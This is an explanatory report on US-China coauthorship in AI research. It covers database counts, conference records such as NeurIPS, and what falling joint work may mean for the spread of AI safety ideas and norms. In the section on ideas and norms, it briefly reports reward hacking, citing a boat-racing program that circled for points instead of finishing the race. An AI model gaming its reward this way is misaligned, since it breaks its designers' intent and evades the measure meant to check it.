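# US-China machine learning coauthorship and the spread of AI safety norms

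## Coauthorship, safety norms and how the US-China research tie grew

The United States and China produce more artificial intelligence (AI) research than any other countries, and their researchers coauthor many papers. The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023), from the body that governs the US National Science Foundation, counted 274,096 AI articles with a Chinese address and 133,601 with an American one between 2003 and 2022. Of these, 13,631 had both, more than for any other pair of countries. The partnership grew fast until about 2019. Several measures suggest that it has since weakened relative to the size of the field, though the measures are inconsistent.

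AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, grew up over much the same period, and people in both countries work on it. A model built in one country can do damage in another, so each country has a stake in how carefully the other's developers work. Joint research may be one way scientists pick up each other's worries and habits of caution. If so, writing fewer papers together could lead American and Chinese AI researchers to share fewer ideas about safety. Joint research may also matter very little, since few joint papers are likely to be about safety and safety researchers publish much of what they find. No study appears to have measured the effect directly.

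### What a coauthorship record shows

Most of the evidence on the research tie comes from bibliometrics, the measurement of research through records of publications, authors, affiliations and citations. The basic unit is the joint paper, which has at least one author affiliated with a US institution and at least one with a Chinese institution, whatever the authors' nationality. The National Science Board also assigns papers to countries by the institutional addresses that authors list.

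Whether a paper counts as joint therefore depends on its authors' addresses, not their nationality. A paper by two Chinese citizens counts if one works at Stanford and the other at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but a paper by a professor from Shanghai and a student from Ohio who both work at Stanford does not. Counting this way misses a lot of contact between Chinese and American researchers. In *Creating and Connecting US and China Science*, Xie and Freeman (2023) used authors' names and past addresses to estimate how many papers from 2018, across the sciences, involved people with experience of both countries. Researchers whose names indicated birth in mainland China appeared on 26.9% of papers with a US address. Researchers in China who had earlier published from a US address appeared on 38.3% of papers with a Chinese address. Joint papers made up only about 12% of either country's output.

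Coauthorship records also cover only finished papers, so two laboratories that talk every week for a year and then drop the project leave no trace in them. Katz and Martin (1997) concluded in *What is Research Collaboration?* that coauthorship is only a partial indicator of collaboration, and that two institutions can appear to collaborate without any two individuals doing so.

Some joint papers involve less contact between the two countries than their addresses imply. Xie and Freeman counted 12,919 researchers who held posts in both countries at once in 2018 and were on an estimated 21.5% of joint papers. Such a researcher might be an excellent channel between the two countries, or might hold one of the posts mainly for the title. Kuan, Chen and Huang (2024), in *Dubious cross-national affiliations obscure the assessment of international research collaboration*, examined papers linking pairs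 of countries among the US, China, the UK and Australia, and found no clear sign of substantial collaboration behind at least 27% of them. The problem was worse between Western countries than in papers with China, but one variety, which they call "Solo Show", was especially pronounced between the US and China. Judging by the name, these are papers by a single author who lists addresses in both countries.

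Researchers can use a stricter definition, but it excludes some joint papers. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, count a paper as a US-China collaboration only if its last author, by convention usually the head of the laboratory, works in one country and a coauthor works in the other. Their count excludes a paper whose first author works in the US, second author in China and last author in Germany, though it is a joint paper by the ordinary definition.

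Coauthorship counts leave out people who are only thanked in a paper. Danús, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact*, used the acknowledgements in journal articles to map who had helped whom. According to Penn Today, the study covered 129,750 political science articles and found that the informal network was larger and denser than the coauthorship network and better predicted a scholar's success. Political science is very different from machine learning, and success in publishing is different from the spread of a norm. Still, if AI research works at all similarly, a count of joint papers captures only the smaller, more formal part of the relationship.

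### Ideas, practices and norms

"Sharing ideas about safety" lumps together things that probably travel in quite different ways.

A safety idea is a claim or concept about how AI can cause harm or be made safe, and a person can learn it by reading. One example is reward hacking, in which a system that learns by maximising a score finds a way to raise the score without doing what its designers wanted. In a well-known case that OpenAI described in 2016, a boat-racing program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points, and never finished the race. A student in Beijing can understand reward hacking from that description without having an American coauthor.

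An evaluation practice is a way of testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, including the skill needed to run the test well. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, a team has to write the instructions, give the model suitable tools, decide how many attempts it gets, and notice when it failed because the surrounding software crashed rather than because the task was too hard. A paper will list the tasks and scores but may leave out much of this know-how. A team without that know-how can run the same test and wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

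A safety norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people follow partly because their peers do. For example, developers might be expected to test new models for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results. Testing takes time, so a company that tests while its rivals do not may fall behind. An engineer can know about the norm and still see no reason to follow it if nobody whose opinion they value follows it.

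Ideas, testing skills and norms overlap a little, since a norm of testing before release has little effect if nobody knows how to test, but distinguishing them affects what counts as evidence. A Chinese paper that cites American work on reward hacking is evidence that the idea reached China, but little evidence that any Chinese company changed how it releases models. A loss of joint work could also slow the spread of testing skills without slowing the spread of ideas.

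Governments also shape norms. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay from China Focus at the University of California San Diego, argues that Washington's change of official vocabulary from "safety" to "security" was substantive, because "safety" implies a risk that both countries share while "security" implies an advantage for one of them. The essay also recounts a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025 at which Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected global governance of AI while China endorsed multilateral oversight, a reversal of the two countries' positions from two years before. If American and Chinese norms diverge after such a shift, the number of joint papers may have had little to do with it.

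### How the tie grew

Official scientific cooperation between the US and China began in 1979, when the two countries normalised relations and signed an agreement on science and technology. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, published by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes scientific exchange as one of the most stable parts of the relationship over the following four decades. Joint publications across all fields grew at double-digit annual rates from 2005 to 2017. AI started from a low base, with fewer than 1,000 joint papers a year before 2010 by the last-author definition of AlShebli and colleagues.

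The growth in US-China coauthorship depended on people who moved between the two countries. In the 2017/18 academic year, according to figures Xie and Freeman compiled, the US had 363,341 students from China, a third of its international students, and 46,256 Chinese scholars. Some stayed and some went home, and both groups kept up their contacts. In 2018, 78.5% of joint papers had at least one author who was either a Chinese-born researcher in the US or a returnee in China. The share would have been about 51% if coauthors had been matched at random. Xie and Freeman call such researchers "nearly necessary" to a US-China collaboration.

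Those figures cover all the sciences, but the pattern in AI is similar. AlShebli and colleagues compared AI scientists who had moved between the two countries with scientists who had not, matching them on career length, output and citations. Of those who had moved from the US to China, 54% went on to write with US-based coauthors, against 3% of the comparison group. For moves in the other direction, the figures were 42% and 1%. Moving may not account for the whole gap, since matching on publication records cannot remove every difference between people who move and people who stay. Collaboration often continues for years after a move. Among scientists who moved to China, the rate of collaboration with the US fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% ten years later, while among those who moved to the US, collaboration with China rose from 45% to 51%. Joint papers therefore partly reflect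 moves that people made a decade earlier.

Microsoft had an outsized part in this. It founded Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998, and Microsoft (2018) described the laboratory as its largest research institute outside the US. In 2002 the company reported signing an agreement with China's Ministry of Education that committed 200 million renminbi over three years to computer science in Chinese universities. By 2005 the laboratory had nine papers at SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference, then a record for a single institution. Baining Guo, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave more weight to its role in training people. He said in Microsoft's *Growing a generation of computer scientists* that over two decades "we trained a lot of young people", many of whom became successful in their fields.

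The laboratory's most famous product is ResNet, a design for image recognition that lets signals skip over layers of a neural network. This made it practical to train a network of 152 layers, when the winner of the field's main contest in 2014 had used 22. TWIML AI's *On AI in China, with Microsoft Research's Peter Lee* points out that few people in the field realise the work came from Beijing. ResNet also tests the definition of a joint paper, because researchers in China did the work as employees of Microsoft, an American company. A database that classifies papers by street address would record no US-China collaboration. Microsoft's position in China has changed since then. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window open* (2026) reports that in 2010 the company regarded leaving the country as unthinkable.

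By the end of the 2010s each country was the other's largest partner in AI. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022), which presents that year's AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, puts the number of joint AI papers in 2021 at 9,660. That was five times the 2010 figure, though slightly below the 2019 peak. The next most productive pair, the US and the UK, had 3,560. The National Science Board counted only 13,631 US-China papers over two decades, so the two sources must be using different sets of papers. They still give the same ranking, as does the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, whose data The National's *Chart of the week* used to report more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, reported from a separate database that China was still the strongest AI collaborator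 of the US, the UK and the EU.

The tie involved prominent researchers. AlShebli and colleagues found that joint papers appeared at the five leading AI conferences at a higher rate than papers either country produced without the other. If researchers copy the conduct of people they admire, a tie among prominent scientists could affect norms more than its share of all papers would lead one to expect.

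### The argument in three links

The case for worrying about lost coauthorship is a chain:

1. Research ties between the US and China in AI have weakened.
2. Ties of this kind carry safety ideas, evaluation practices or safety norms.
3. No other channel makes up for what the lost ties carried.

Fewer joint papers mean less sharing on safety only if all three conditions hold. They might all hold for skill in testing, for example, but not for ideas.

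Publication databases, conference records and career records can help show whether the ties have weakened. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.4 million AI publications, place the peak of collaboration in 2017–2021, followed by a strategic split. But joint papers can fall without an equal fall in contact. Xie and Freeman found that between 2018 and 2022, the number of papers in all sciences rose by 55% for returnees in China and by 11% for Chinese-born researchers in the US. If political rivalry weakened the ties, for instance through the US Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018, it may also have separately made the two countries' safety norms diverge.

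Network models, experiments on how behaviour spreads, and the history of skills and norms that crossed earlier political divides can help show whether research ties transmit anything. Citations also provide some evidence. Xie and Freeman examined how often papers with only US addresses cited work from China. For every 100 citations to papers from the rest of the world, those with a Chinese-born author gave 18 to papers from China, and the others gave 10. Personal background seems to affect what people read, though part of the gap could come from subject matter if Chinese-born researchers in the US tend to work on topics where Chinese laboratories are strong. Citations are also evidence only of the spread of ideas, and provide almost no evidence of who can run a test properly or feels obliged to run one.

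The claim that nothing replaces the lost ties looks weakest for ideas. The AI policy specialist Michael Sellitto told Tech Monitor that most academic AI research "is intended to be published openly", so Chinese researchers would get most of it without any joint project. Evidence about practices and norms has to come from comparing the safety documents and tests that developers in each country produce, and from records of direct meetings between the two sides. Similar documents would suggest that some channel still works, although a company can copy a rival's wording without adopting its practices.

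Reading each other's papers is a lopsided substitute for coauthorship. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that, across disciplines, China's tendency to cite American research far exceeds the US tendency to cite Chinese research, which is almost nonexistent. The Quincy Institute reports that Chinese AI researchers still cite and build on American work even as direct coauthorship falls. If safety research follows the same pattern, Chinese researchers could keep up with American ideas fairly well after joint work ends, but American researchers would be more likely to miss Chinese findings.

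## Publication databases: how many joint AI papers there are

Researchers have used four main measures of the AI research tie between the US and China, and these can move in different directions even when calculated from the same list of papers. Suppose the world publishes N AI papers in a given year, of which U have a US address, C have a Chinese address and J have both.

- The raw count is J.
- The share of each country's papers is J / U for the US and J / C for China.
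- The observed-to-expected ratio is J / E, where E = U × C / N. This E is the number of joint papers that would appear if US and Chinese addresses landed on papers independently of each other.
- The z-score is (J − E) / σ. Here E and σ are the average and the standard deviation of the number of joint papers in a null model, a set of randomised networks that shows how many joint papers the two countries would have by chance.

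The numbers in this example are invented, but China's output grows much faster than everyone else's, as it does in the real world.

| Invented example | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| World papers (N) | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| US papers (U) | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Chinese papers (C) | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Joint papers (J) | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of US papers | 10% | 10% |
| Share of Chinese papers | 15% | 5% |
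| Expected joint papers (E) | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A reporter could accurately describe these figures as growth of 67%, stability, a fall of two thirds or a fall of half. Which description matters for safety depends on how safety ideas and habits spread. If Chinese researchers pick up habits of caution mainly from American coauthors, the fall from 15% to 5% is worrying, because the typical Chinese researcher now has much less contact with Americans. If a few well-placed collaborations are enough to bring an idea into a country, the rise from 3,000 to 5,000 joint papers is an improvement.

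Some of the fall is almost unavoidable. To keep 15% of Chinese papers joint in the later year, the two countries would have to write 15,000 papers together, or 30% of all US papers. A ratio below 1 is also normal, because most papers come from a single country and almost any pair of countries will fall short of E. The ratio is useful for tracking changes over time and for comparing the US and China with other pairs.

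The z-score is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it depends on how much the number of joint papers varies under the null model. If σ were the square root of E, as it is for many random counts, the z-score in the example would drop from −39 to −106. But it would drop to −71 even if the ratio had stayed at 0.5, because there are more papers. A falling z-score can therefore mean that two countries are writing fewer joint papers relative to the number expected, that the field is growing, or both.

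### The raw counts

The sources disagree even on whether the number of joint AI papers rose or fell in 2021. Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reports that the 2022 edition of the AI Index put the total at about 9,660, down at least 3% from above 10,000 the year before. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2023 edition, which reported a 2.1% rise for the same year. The 2023 edition also revised its figure for growth since 2010 from fivefold to about fourfold. ETO found a rise of about 3% in its own data, and contrasted it with a Japanese government analysis in which joint US-China papers across all fields fell by 5% in 2021, their first fall in 28 years.

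These changes are probably too small for their direction to matter. All three AI figures imply that a decade of rapid growth had nearly stopped by 2021. The 2.1% rise was the smallest since 2010, and ETO noted that joint work was growing more slowly than before while the field as a whole was booming.

For later years, the longest AI series is the one that Zhang and colleagues built from Web of Science, a subscription database owned by the company Clarivate. They divide 2000–2025 into four phases:

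- a Western-led network with one centre (2000–2009)
- China's rise and the emergence of two centres (2010–2016)
- peak collaboration under political strain (2017–2021)
- "strategic bifurcation" (2022–2025)

The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) uses the same research to date the partnership's peak more exactly, to 2019, and reports that the joint share of publications has declined in recent years. Marina Zhang, the lead author, says collaboration networks are "forming a more bifurcated pattern", with one cluster around each country.

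Even so, the two countries remain each other's main partners by volume. Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research technology company Digital Science, analysed data up to 2024 for the report that Ellis described, and found that China was still the main partner of the US. In the ETO data that The National used, the UK and Australia came a distant second and third among China's partners. ETO still maintains the database behind these figures, the *Country Activity Tracker*, and last updated it in December 2025.

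### Joint papers relative to a growing field

China's output has grown so fast that joint papers would have had to multiply just to keep their share. For example, The Wire China reports that 40% of the 40,000 articles published in 2025 by the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, had corresponding authors based in China, double the 2020 figure.

Across all sciences, the share of China's papers that have foreign coauthors has fallen, while the number of such papers has kept rising. Scientific American reports that the share peaked in 2018 at 26.6% of China's articles in Clarivate's InCites database, or roughly 110,000 articles. By 2023 the share had dropped by 7.2%, while China's total output had almost doubled to 759,000. If the drop is in percentage points, as seems likely, the number of articles with foreign coauthors rose to about 147,000. Most of the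 drop comes from papers with US coauthors, whose share of China's output fell by 6.4% between its 2017 peak and 2023, the largest decline for any country in the analysis.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, found a fall in the raw volume of joint work as well. Its data cover more than 7 million Web of Science papers in 74 "critical technologies", so AI is only one part of them. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, which ASPI published in November 2025, dates the peak to 2019. Nearly half of China's international collaborations involved US scientists in 2016, against slightly more than a quarter by the time of the article. ASPI also calculates a "collaboration intensity":

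I = W / √(R₁ × R₂)

W is the volume of joint work, weighted so that a paper counts for less if it also has authors from other countries, and R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' total research outputs. By this measure, US-China collaboration is gradually returning to its 2005 level, when China produced 13% of the research in the dataset, compared with nearly 40% now.

Intensity falls when one partner outgrows the other, even if the smaller partner does the same share of its work jointly. Without the weighting, intensity is the geometric mean of the two shares J / U and J / C, so in the invented example it falls from 12.2% to 7.1% although the US share stays the same. ASPI's result is good evidence that joint work has not kept pace with Chinese science. It is weaker evidence that American researchers have turned away from China, though the falling volume since 2019 suggests they have.

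Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) make the most careful use of a null model for AI in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*. They built a network of countries for each year from 1990 to 2021, using 1,992,760 AI papers from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. Each link between two countries is weighted by their number of joint papers. For each year, they also generated 500 randomised networks that preserve, on average, each country's number of partner countries and total number of joint papers, but otherwise leave the pairing to chance.

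Raw counts of joint papers can mislead because some countries collaborate internationally much more than others. In 2021, researchers in France wrote 198 papers with colleagues in Italy and only 52 with colleagues in Tunisia, so a raw count would make the Italian tie look nearly four times as strong. But those 52 papers were almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's.

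The US and China have been the pair with the most joint AI papers since 2008, and the number rose throughout the period. The number that the null model predicted rose faster. By this measure the two countries have been drifting apart since the 2000s, long before the US government began restricting research ties in the late 2010s. Politics may have widened the gap, but something else must have opened it. (A later section deals with causes.)

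Gallo and colleagues also report that the US has "significant" ties with 46 countries and China with only 17, and that the US-China tie is not among them. A tie is significant if its z-score, averaged over 2017–2021, is above 2. This test is demanding because the number of papers on a link in their main null model follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is about as large as its mean when the mean is large. For big research partners, the z-score is therefore close to J / E − 1. Such a pair needs about three times its expected number of papers to score above 2, and cannot score much below −1 however little it collaborates. The missing US-China link therefore means only that the two countries' joint papers do not greatly exceed the number the model expects.

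That property also has an advantage. Because the z-score stays close to the ratio, it does not automatically fall as the number of papers grows, whereas it would under the square-root formula. Gallo and colleagues also found the drift when they corrected for the model's large variance and when they used a different method of randomising. However, the baseline uses each country's international papers rather than its total output, so the measure would not show a fall in the share of China's papers written with foreign coauthors overall.

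*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, a study of all sciences, finds a similar trend using a different method. It estimates how willing researchers in two countries are to work together after adjusting for how much each city publishes and how far apart the cities are. The adjustment for distance matters because the US and China are far apart, and distance now reduces international collaboration more than it used to (the average coefficient rose from 0.37 in 2000 to 0.48 in 2022). Even after these adjustments, the US and China showed minimal preference for each other throughout the period, and that preference fell further from 2015. Other countries' preference for China grew, and from about 2010 they tended to prefer it to the US as a partner.

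The studies date the turn anywhere from the 2000s to 2019, partly because they use different measures. A relative measure starts to fall as soon as the number of joint papers grows more slowly than the field, which can happen many years before the raw count peaks.

### Differences within AI

AI is a broad field, and work on image recognition may have little bearing on safety. Li and colleagues compared five subfields using 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. In 2020–2024, the US-China pair accounted for about 12.4% of all international collaboration in these papers, the largest share of any country pair. Its share reached about 15% in research on the web and information retrieval, but was only about 8% in machine learning, the subfield most closely connected with today's large models. That was below the US-UK and US-Germany shares in machine learning.

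The same study also measured international collaboration in general. The share of papers with authors from more than one country rose in most subfields, reaching 40% in computer vision by 2020–2024, but the share of author pairs who worked in different countries mostly peaked in 2010–2014 and then fell. Li and colleagues suspect that declining exchange between China and the US is the main reason for the fall.

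Larger teams could explain much of the drop instead. A paper with n authors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If exactly one author works abroad, n − 1 of those pairs are international, so the international proportion is 2/n, or 100% for a paper with two authors and 40% for a paper with five. Average team size grew in every subfield, for example from 2.5 to 4.5 authors at the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI. The pair measure could therefore have dropped sharply even if no laboratory lost a foreign partner. A smaller proportion of international pairs might still matter for habits that people pick up by working closely together, but it does not show a loss of joint papers.

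Machine learning is the exception. Both measures fell steeply, and only 5% of author pairs were international in 2020–2024. That figure is hard to believe. Over the same years, the share of machine learning papers with an industry author also fell, to 11%, although companies were investing heavily in the subject. Both figures depend on OpenAlex recording authors' affiliations, which it sometimes fails to do. Li and colleagues' list of the most cited papers has no institution for the first author of the paper on PyTorch, a programming library that most of the field uses. If OpenAlex lacks affiliations for many recent machine learning papers, international and industrial collaboration would both appear to fall sharply. The 8% figure for the US-China pair is less affected by missing affiliations, since it is a share of the collaborations that OpenAlex did identify, but it could still be wrong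 if affiliations are missing more often for some countries than for others.

There is little sign of a general retreat from international work in AI. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports that the Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University surveyed 118,000 papers from early 2025 to early 2026 and put international collaboration between institutions at 29.9%.

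### Why the databases disagree

The National Science Board's count averages under 700 joint AI papers a year over two decades, ETO's averages about 4,600 a year over one decade, and the AI Index counted 9,660 in 2021 alone. Some of the difference comes from the periods covered, but most of it must come from which papers each source collects and how it counts them.

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which traditional databases cover unevenly. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, worked from the PDFs of AAAI and IJCAI papers because the usual databases lacked some articles and metadata. AlShebli and colleagues found that joint US-China papers appear at leading conferences at a higher rate than either country's other papers, so a database with weak conference coverage probably undercounts them.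 ETO's *Keeping up with AI around the world* describes a much broader corpus of over 270 million documents, including preprints, conference papers and journal articles. Broad databases can also lead to overcounting. OpenAlex, for instance, treats the preprint, conference and journal versions of a work as separate records, so a careless count could include one collaboration three times.

Sources also define AI differently, which changes their counts of each country's AI papers. The National Science Board counted about twice as many AI articles from China as from the US, while *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found 14% more from the US. China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise* cites a recent report that puts China's share of the world's AI papers at 17.8%, far below the Association for Computing Machinery's figure of 40%. Halving a country's share of the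 field halves the expected number of joint papers, so comparing observed-to-expected ratios from different databases is of little use, and trends within a single database are safer.

The totals also depend on the counting rules. Under whole counting, a paper by nine Chinese authors and one American counts as one joint paper. ASPI gives a paper less weight when it has authors from other countries, and AlShebli and colleagues use a last-author rule that excludes some joint papers altogether. As international teams get larger, ASPI's weighted volume can fall while the whole count rises.

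Databases keep adding papers long after publication, so the most recent counts are usually too low. This delay may be why the AI Index reported a fall for 2021 in one edition and a rise in the next, though a change in its sources or definitions could have had the same effect. Any drop in 2025, the last year that Zhang and colleagues cover, could also be a result of the delay.

Finally, a paper can stop counting as joint because an author lists only one of their two affiliations. Researchers with posts in both countries were on about a fifth of the joint papers that Xie and Freeman studied. If all of them had listed only one affiliation, the count could have fallen without anyone ending a collaboration. It would have fallen by less than a fifth, because many of those papers also had other authors who made them joint. None of these databases can show whether a fall in the count comes from dropped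 affiliations or ended collaborations.

### Which claims of decline hold up

Two claims hold in every source that can be used to test them. The first is that the rapid growth in joint AI papers had ended by about 2021, whether the count then fell slightly or rose slowly. The second is that joint papers have grown more slowly than research output overall, and especially than China's research output. This second claim holds regardless of the choice of database or null model, although some of the evidence for it comes from sciences other than AI.

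The popular claim that Americans and Chinese now write fewer AI papers together is less secure. ASPI's data show a falling volume across many technologies since 2019, which fits Zhang and colleagues' dating of the peak. But Gallo and colleagues and ETO both found rising numbers up to 2021. A moderate fall since then seems more likely than not. Measuring its size would require a count based on one fixed set of conferences and journals, made a few years later to include late entries.

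It is also unclear whether joint papers have fallen as a share of American AI research. The studies divide joint papers either by Chinese output or by the two countries' combined output, and China's growth dominates both measures. This matters for safety because, if the American share has held steady, American AI researchers are as likely as ever to have Chinese coauthors. Most of the lost contact would then be on the Chinese side, where a much larger research community shares roughly the same number of American partners.

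### Citations between the two countries

Citations are a rough record of what researchers learn from each other without writing together. Gallo and colleagues applied their null model to citations too, and found that those between American and Chinese AI papers rose steadily but, like joint papers, fell further behind what each country's citation totals would predict. So reading, as far as citations measure it, has not made up for the relative loss of coauthorship.

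Across all sciences, Chinese researchers cite American papers far more readily than American researchers cite Chinese ones. Gallo and colleagues' figures hide this imbalance because they combine citations in both directions. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) separated the directions for papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Chinese institutions cited American and European work less than expected, and the reverse was also true. NeurIPS authors submit to the same reviewers and attend the same event, so physical and institutional separation cannot fully explain the low citation rates.

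A country's publication volume also complicates the interpretation of its domestic citations. If Chinese researchers wrote 40% of all papers and everyone chose references at random, 40% of the references in Chinese papers would be to Chinese work, without any favouritism. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) tries to separate this mechanical effect from a real preference for domestic work. China drops from second to fourth place in influence in top journals for 2000–2021, behind the US, the UK and Germany, when one excludes citations from a country's own researchers. In AI, *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* found that at most half of the citations to Chinese papers came from abroad, compared with more than half for American papers. Each country still supplied a sizeable part of the other's citations.

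*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* found that distance affects international citations much less than coauthorship. Its effect on citations never exceeded about 0.02, which is encouraging for the spread of safety ideas. The study also followed 8,179 researchers who moved abroad and found that their coauthors changed quickly, while the countries that cited them hardly changed. A Chinese safety researcher who moves to California may therefore find American collaborators but not many more American readers.

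### Bridge countries

If American and Chinese researchers work together less than their size would predict, researchers in other countries might connect them. Zhang and colleagues recommend that governments support intermediary "bridge" nations. Gallo and colleagues tried to identify some by examining how ties changed between 2000 and 2021 among the 30 countries that produce the most AI research. The UK and Germany moved closer to the US and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the US. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both, which made them the natural candidates for bridges.

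Whether this last group appears depends on the null model. In a supplementary test, Gallo and colleagues randomised the network by repeatedly swapping partners between pairs of links, which keeps every country's total fixed exactly rather than on average. The split between the US and China remained, but no country moved closer to both. France, Israel and the Netherlands moved towards only one of them, while Canada, Italy and Japan moved towards neither. Gallo and colleagues trust their main model more, because swapping may not shuffle the heaviest links thoroughly and because the bridge countries survived their correction for variance. The bridge countries are therefore a plausible finding, but much shakier than the split itself.

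These categories also describe how ties changed, not how strong they were. India moved away from the US over the two decades but still had a significant tie with it at the end. And a country can appear as a bridge on the map without connecting the two sides. If one laboratory in Paris publishes with Stanford and another in Lyon publishes with Tsinghua, France has links to both the US and China, but nothing passes between them through France unless the two laboratories talk to each other.

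## Conference records: who publishes, who attends and who is excluded

Counting the papers at a single conference avoids many of these disagreements between databases, because each conference publishes a full list of the papers it accepts. Unusually among the sciences, machine learning gives conferences more weight than journals, mainly because they are faster. Authors who met the May 2026 deadline for NeurIPS could present their work that December, while a journal may take much longer, with no guaranteed date. Journal authors also come to conferences to find an audience. NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 papers from three journals a place at that year's meeting, to increase their visibility and prompt discussion. Its main track had accepted 5,290 papers the year before.

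The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's largest federation for technology professionals, grades conferences. Chinese universities use those grades in promotions and performance reviews, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网).

### What people gain by attending

Anyone can download a conference paper, but people who attend can also question the authors, most of whom stand beside a poster and talk to whoever stops. A team that cannot get a test for dangerous abilities to work might learn more from ten minutes of conversation than from the paper. Attendance therefore probably matters more for spreading evaluation practices than for spreading safety ideas.

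Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller, less formal meetings on a single subject, and tutorials for people new to a subject. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals and 19 of 62 tutorials.

Companies attend the conferences to hire. KrASIA reports that at NeurIPS 2025, recruiters from a company with offices in California, Seattle and Beijing spoke to candidates in both English and Chinese. At ICML, another leading machine learning conference, held in Seoul in July 2026, Chinese technology companies competed for recruits at their exhibition stands and then over dinner, according to 雷峰网's *ICML 2026现场直击*.

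Much of the contact between conference participants happens before anyone travels. Researchers review each other's submissions without knowing who wrote them, so a reviewer in Beijing may assess a paper from Berkeley. Senior researchers also run the event together. The organisers of the 2026 conference include Yisen Wang of Peking University, who helps run the tutorials, and a researcher from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, who co-chairs the evaluations and datasets track.

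The NeurIPS handbook (2026) also requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. The conference's code of ethics asks authors to consider how others could use their work to injure people, and recommends safeguards for releasing any model with a high risk of misuse. The organisers can revoke a paper's publication if its authors break the code. Authors at Tsinghua and Stanford fill in the same checklist, so a safety norm could reach Chinese laboratories without a single joint paper. This channel may be weak, because authors can treat the checklist as a formality, and the code applies to research papers, while the norms that matter most for safety concern what companies do before they release a product.

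NeurIPS 2026, which opened on 6 December, is the first to meet on three continents. The main site is Sydney, and satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris start three days later. The extra sites may help people who cannot get a visa for one of the countries, but an American who presents in Atlanta is unlikely to meet by chance a Chinese researcher who presents in Sydney. *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), describes Sydney's invited talks as centred on science and industry and Atlanta's on the social effects of AI. One of the Sydney talks, by Satinder Singh of Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, is about making AI agents act in line with human values.

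### Joint papers at NeurIPS

WIRED counted US-China joint papers at NeurIPS by having an AI coding agent read the papers. It found 134 among the 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 among the 5,290 in 2025. The number of joint papers rose by 5% while the total rose by 18%, so the joint share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

That fall is too small to mean much. To match the 2024 share, the 2025 conference would have needed about 158 joint papers, only 17 more than WIRED found. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, and so could errors in the count. The agent has to find the affiliations in each paper and assign each one to a country, and a laboratory such as Microsoft's in Beijing could count as either American or Chinese. Such errors would distort the totals more than the trend if the agent made them equally often in both years.

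WIRED's total for 2025 matches the number of main-track papers in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), so it appears to leave out workshops, where researchers often present earlier-stage work. It also leaves out rejected joint papers, and reviewers rejected about three quarters of the 21,575 valid submissions.

The 2.7% share understates how common joint work is for researchers in either country, because the total includes papers with no American or Chinese author. If Chinese institutions were on half of the 5,290 papers, 5.3% of their papers would be joint. Still, joint work is rare enough that someone at the centre of the field can miss it. Ren Mengye of New York University, the conference's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any, collaborations across China and the U.S."

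Researchers who never write together may still build on each other's models. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers devised the neural network architecture behind today's models, while the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen have changed other practices in the industry. This exchange helps technical progress but may do little for safety. A developer in California can download Alibaba's Qwen without learning how the company tested it or why.

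### The shift in authorship towards China

Chinese institutions overtook American ones in the number of papers at NeurIPS in 2025, according to an analysis by AI World, a tool that maps the AI industry and research. Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. KrASIA, which used the same data, reports that Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences came third and fourth.

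If Chinese papers at NeurIPS grew faster than the conference as a whole between 2024 and 2025, as seems likely, WIRED's figures imply that the share of them with an American coauthor fell. The share of American papers with a Chinese coauthor could have risen or fallen. It rose if the number of American papers grew by less than 5%. WIRED's count is therefore consistent with the publication databases, where the share of papers coauthored with the other country seems to have fallen more for China than for the US.

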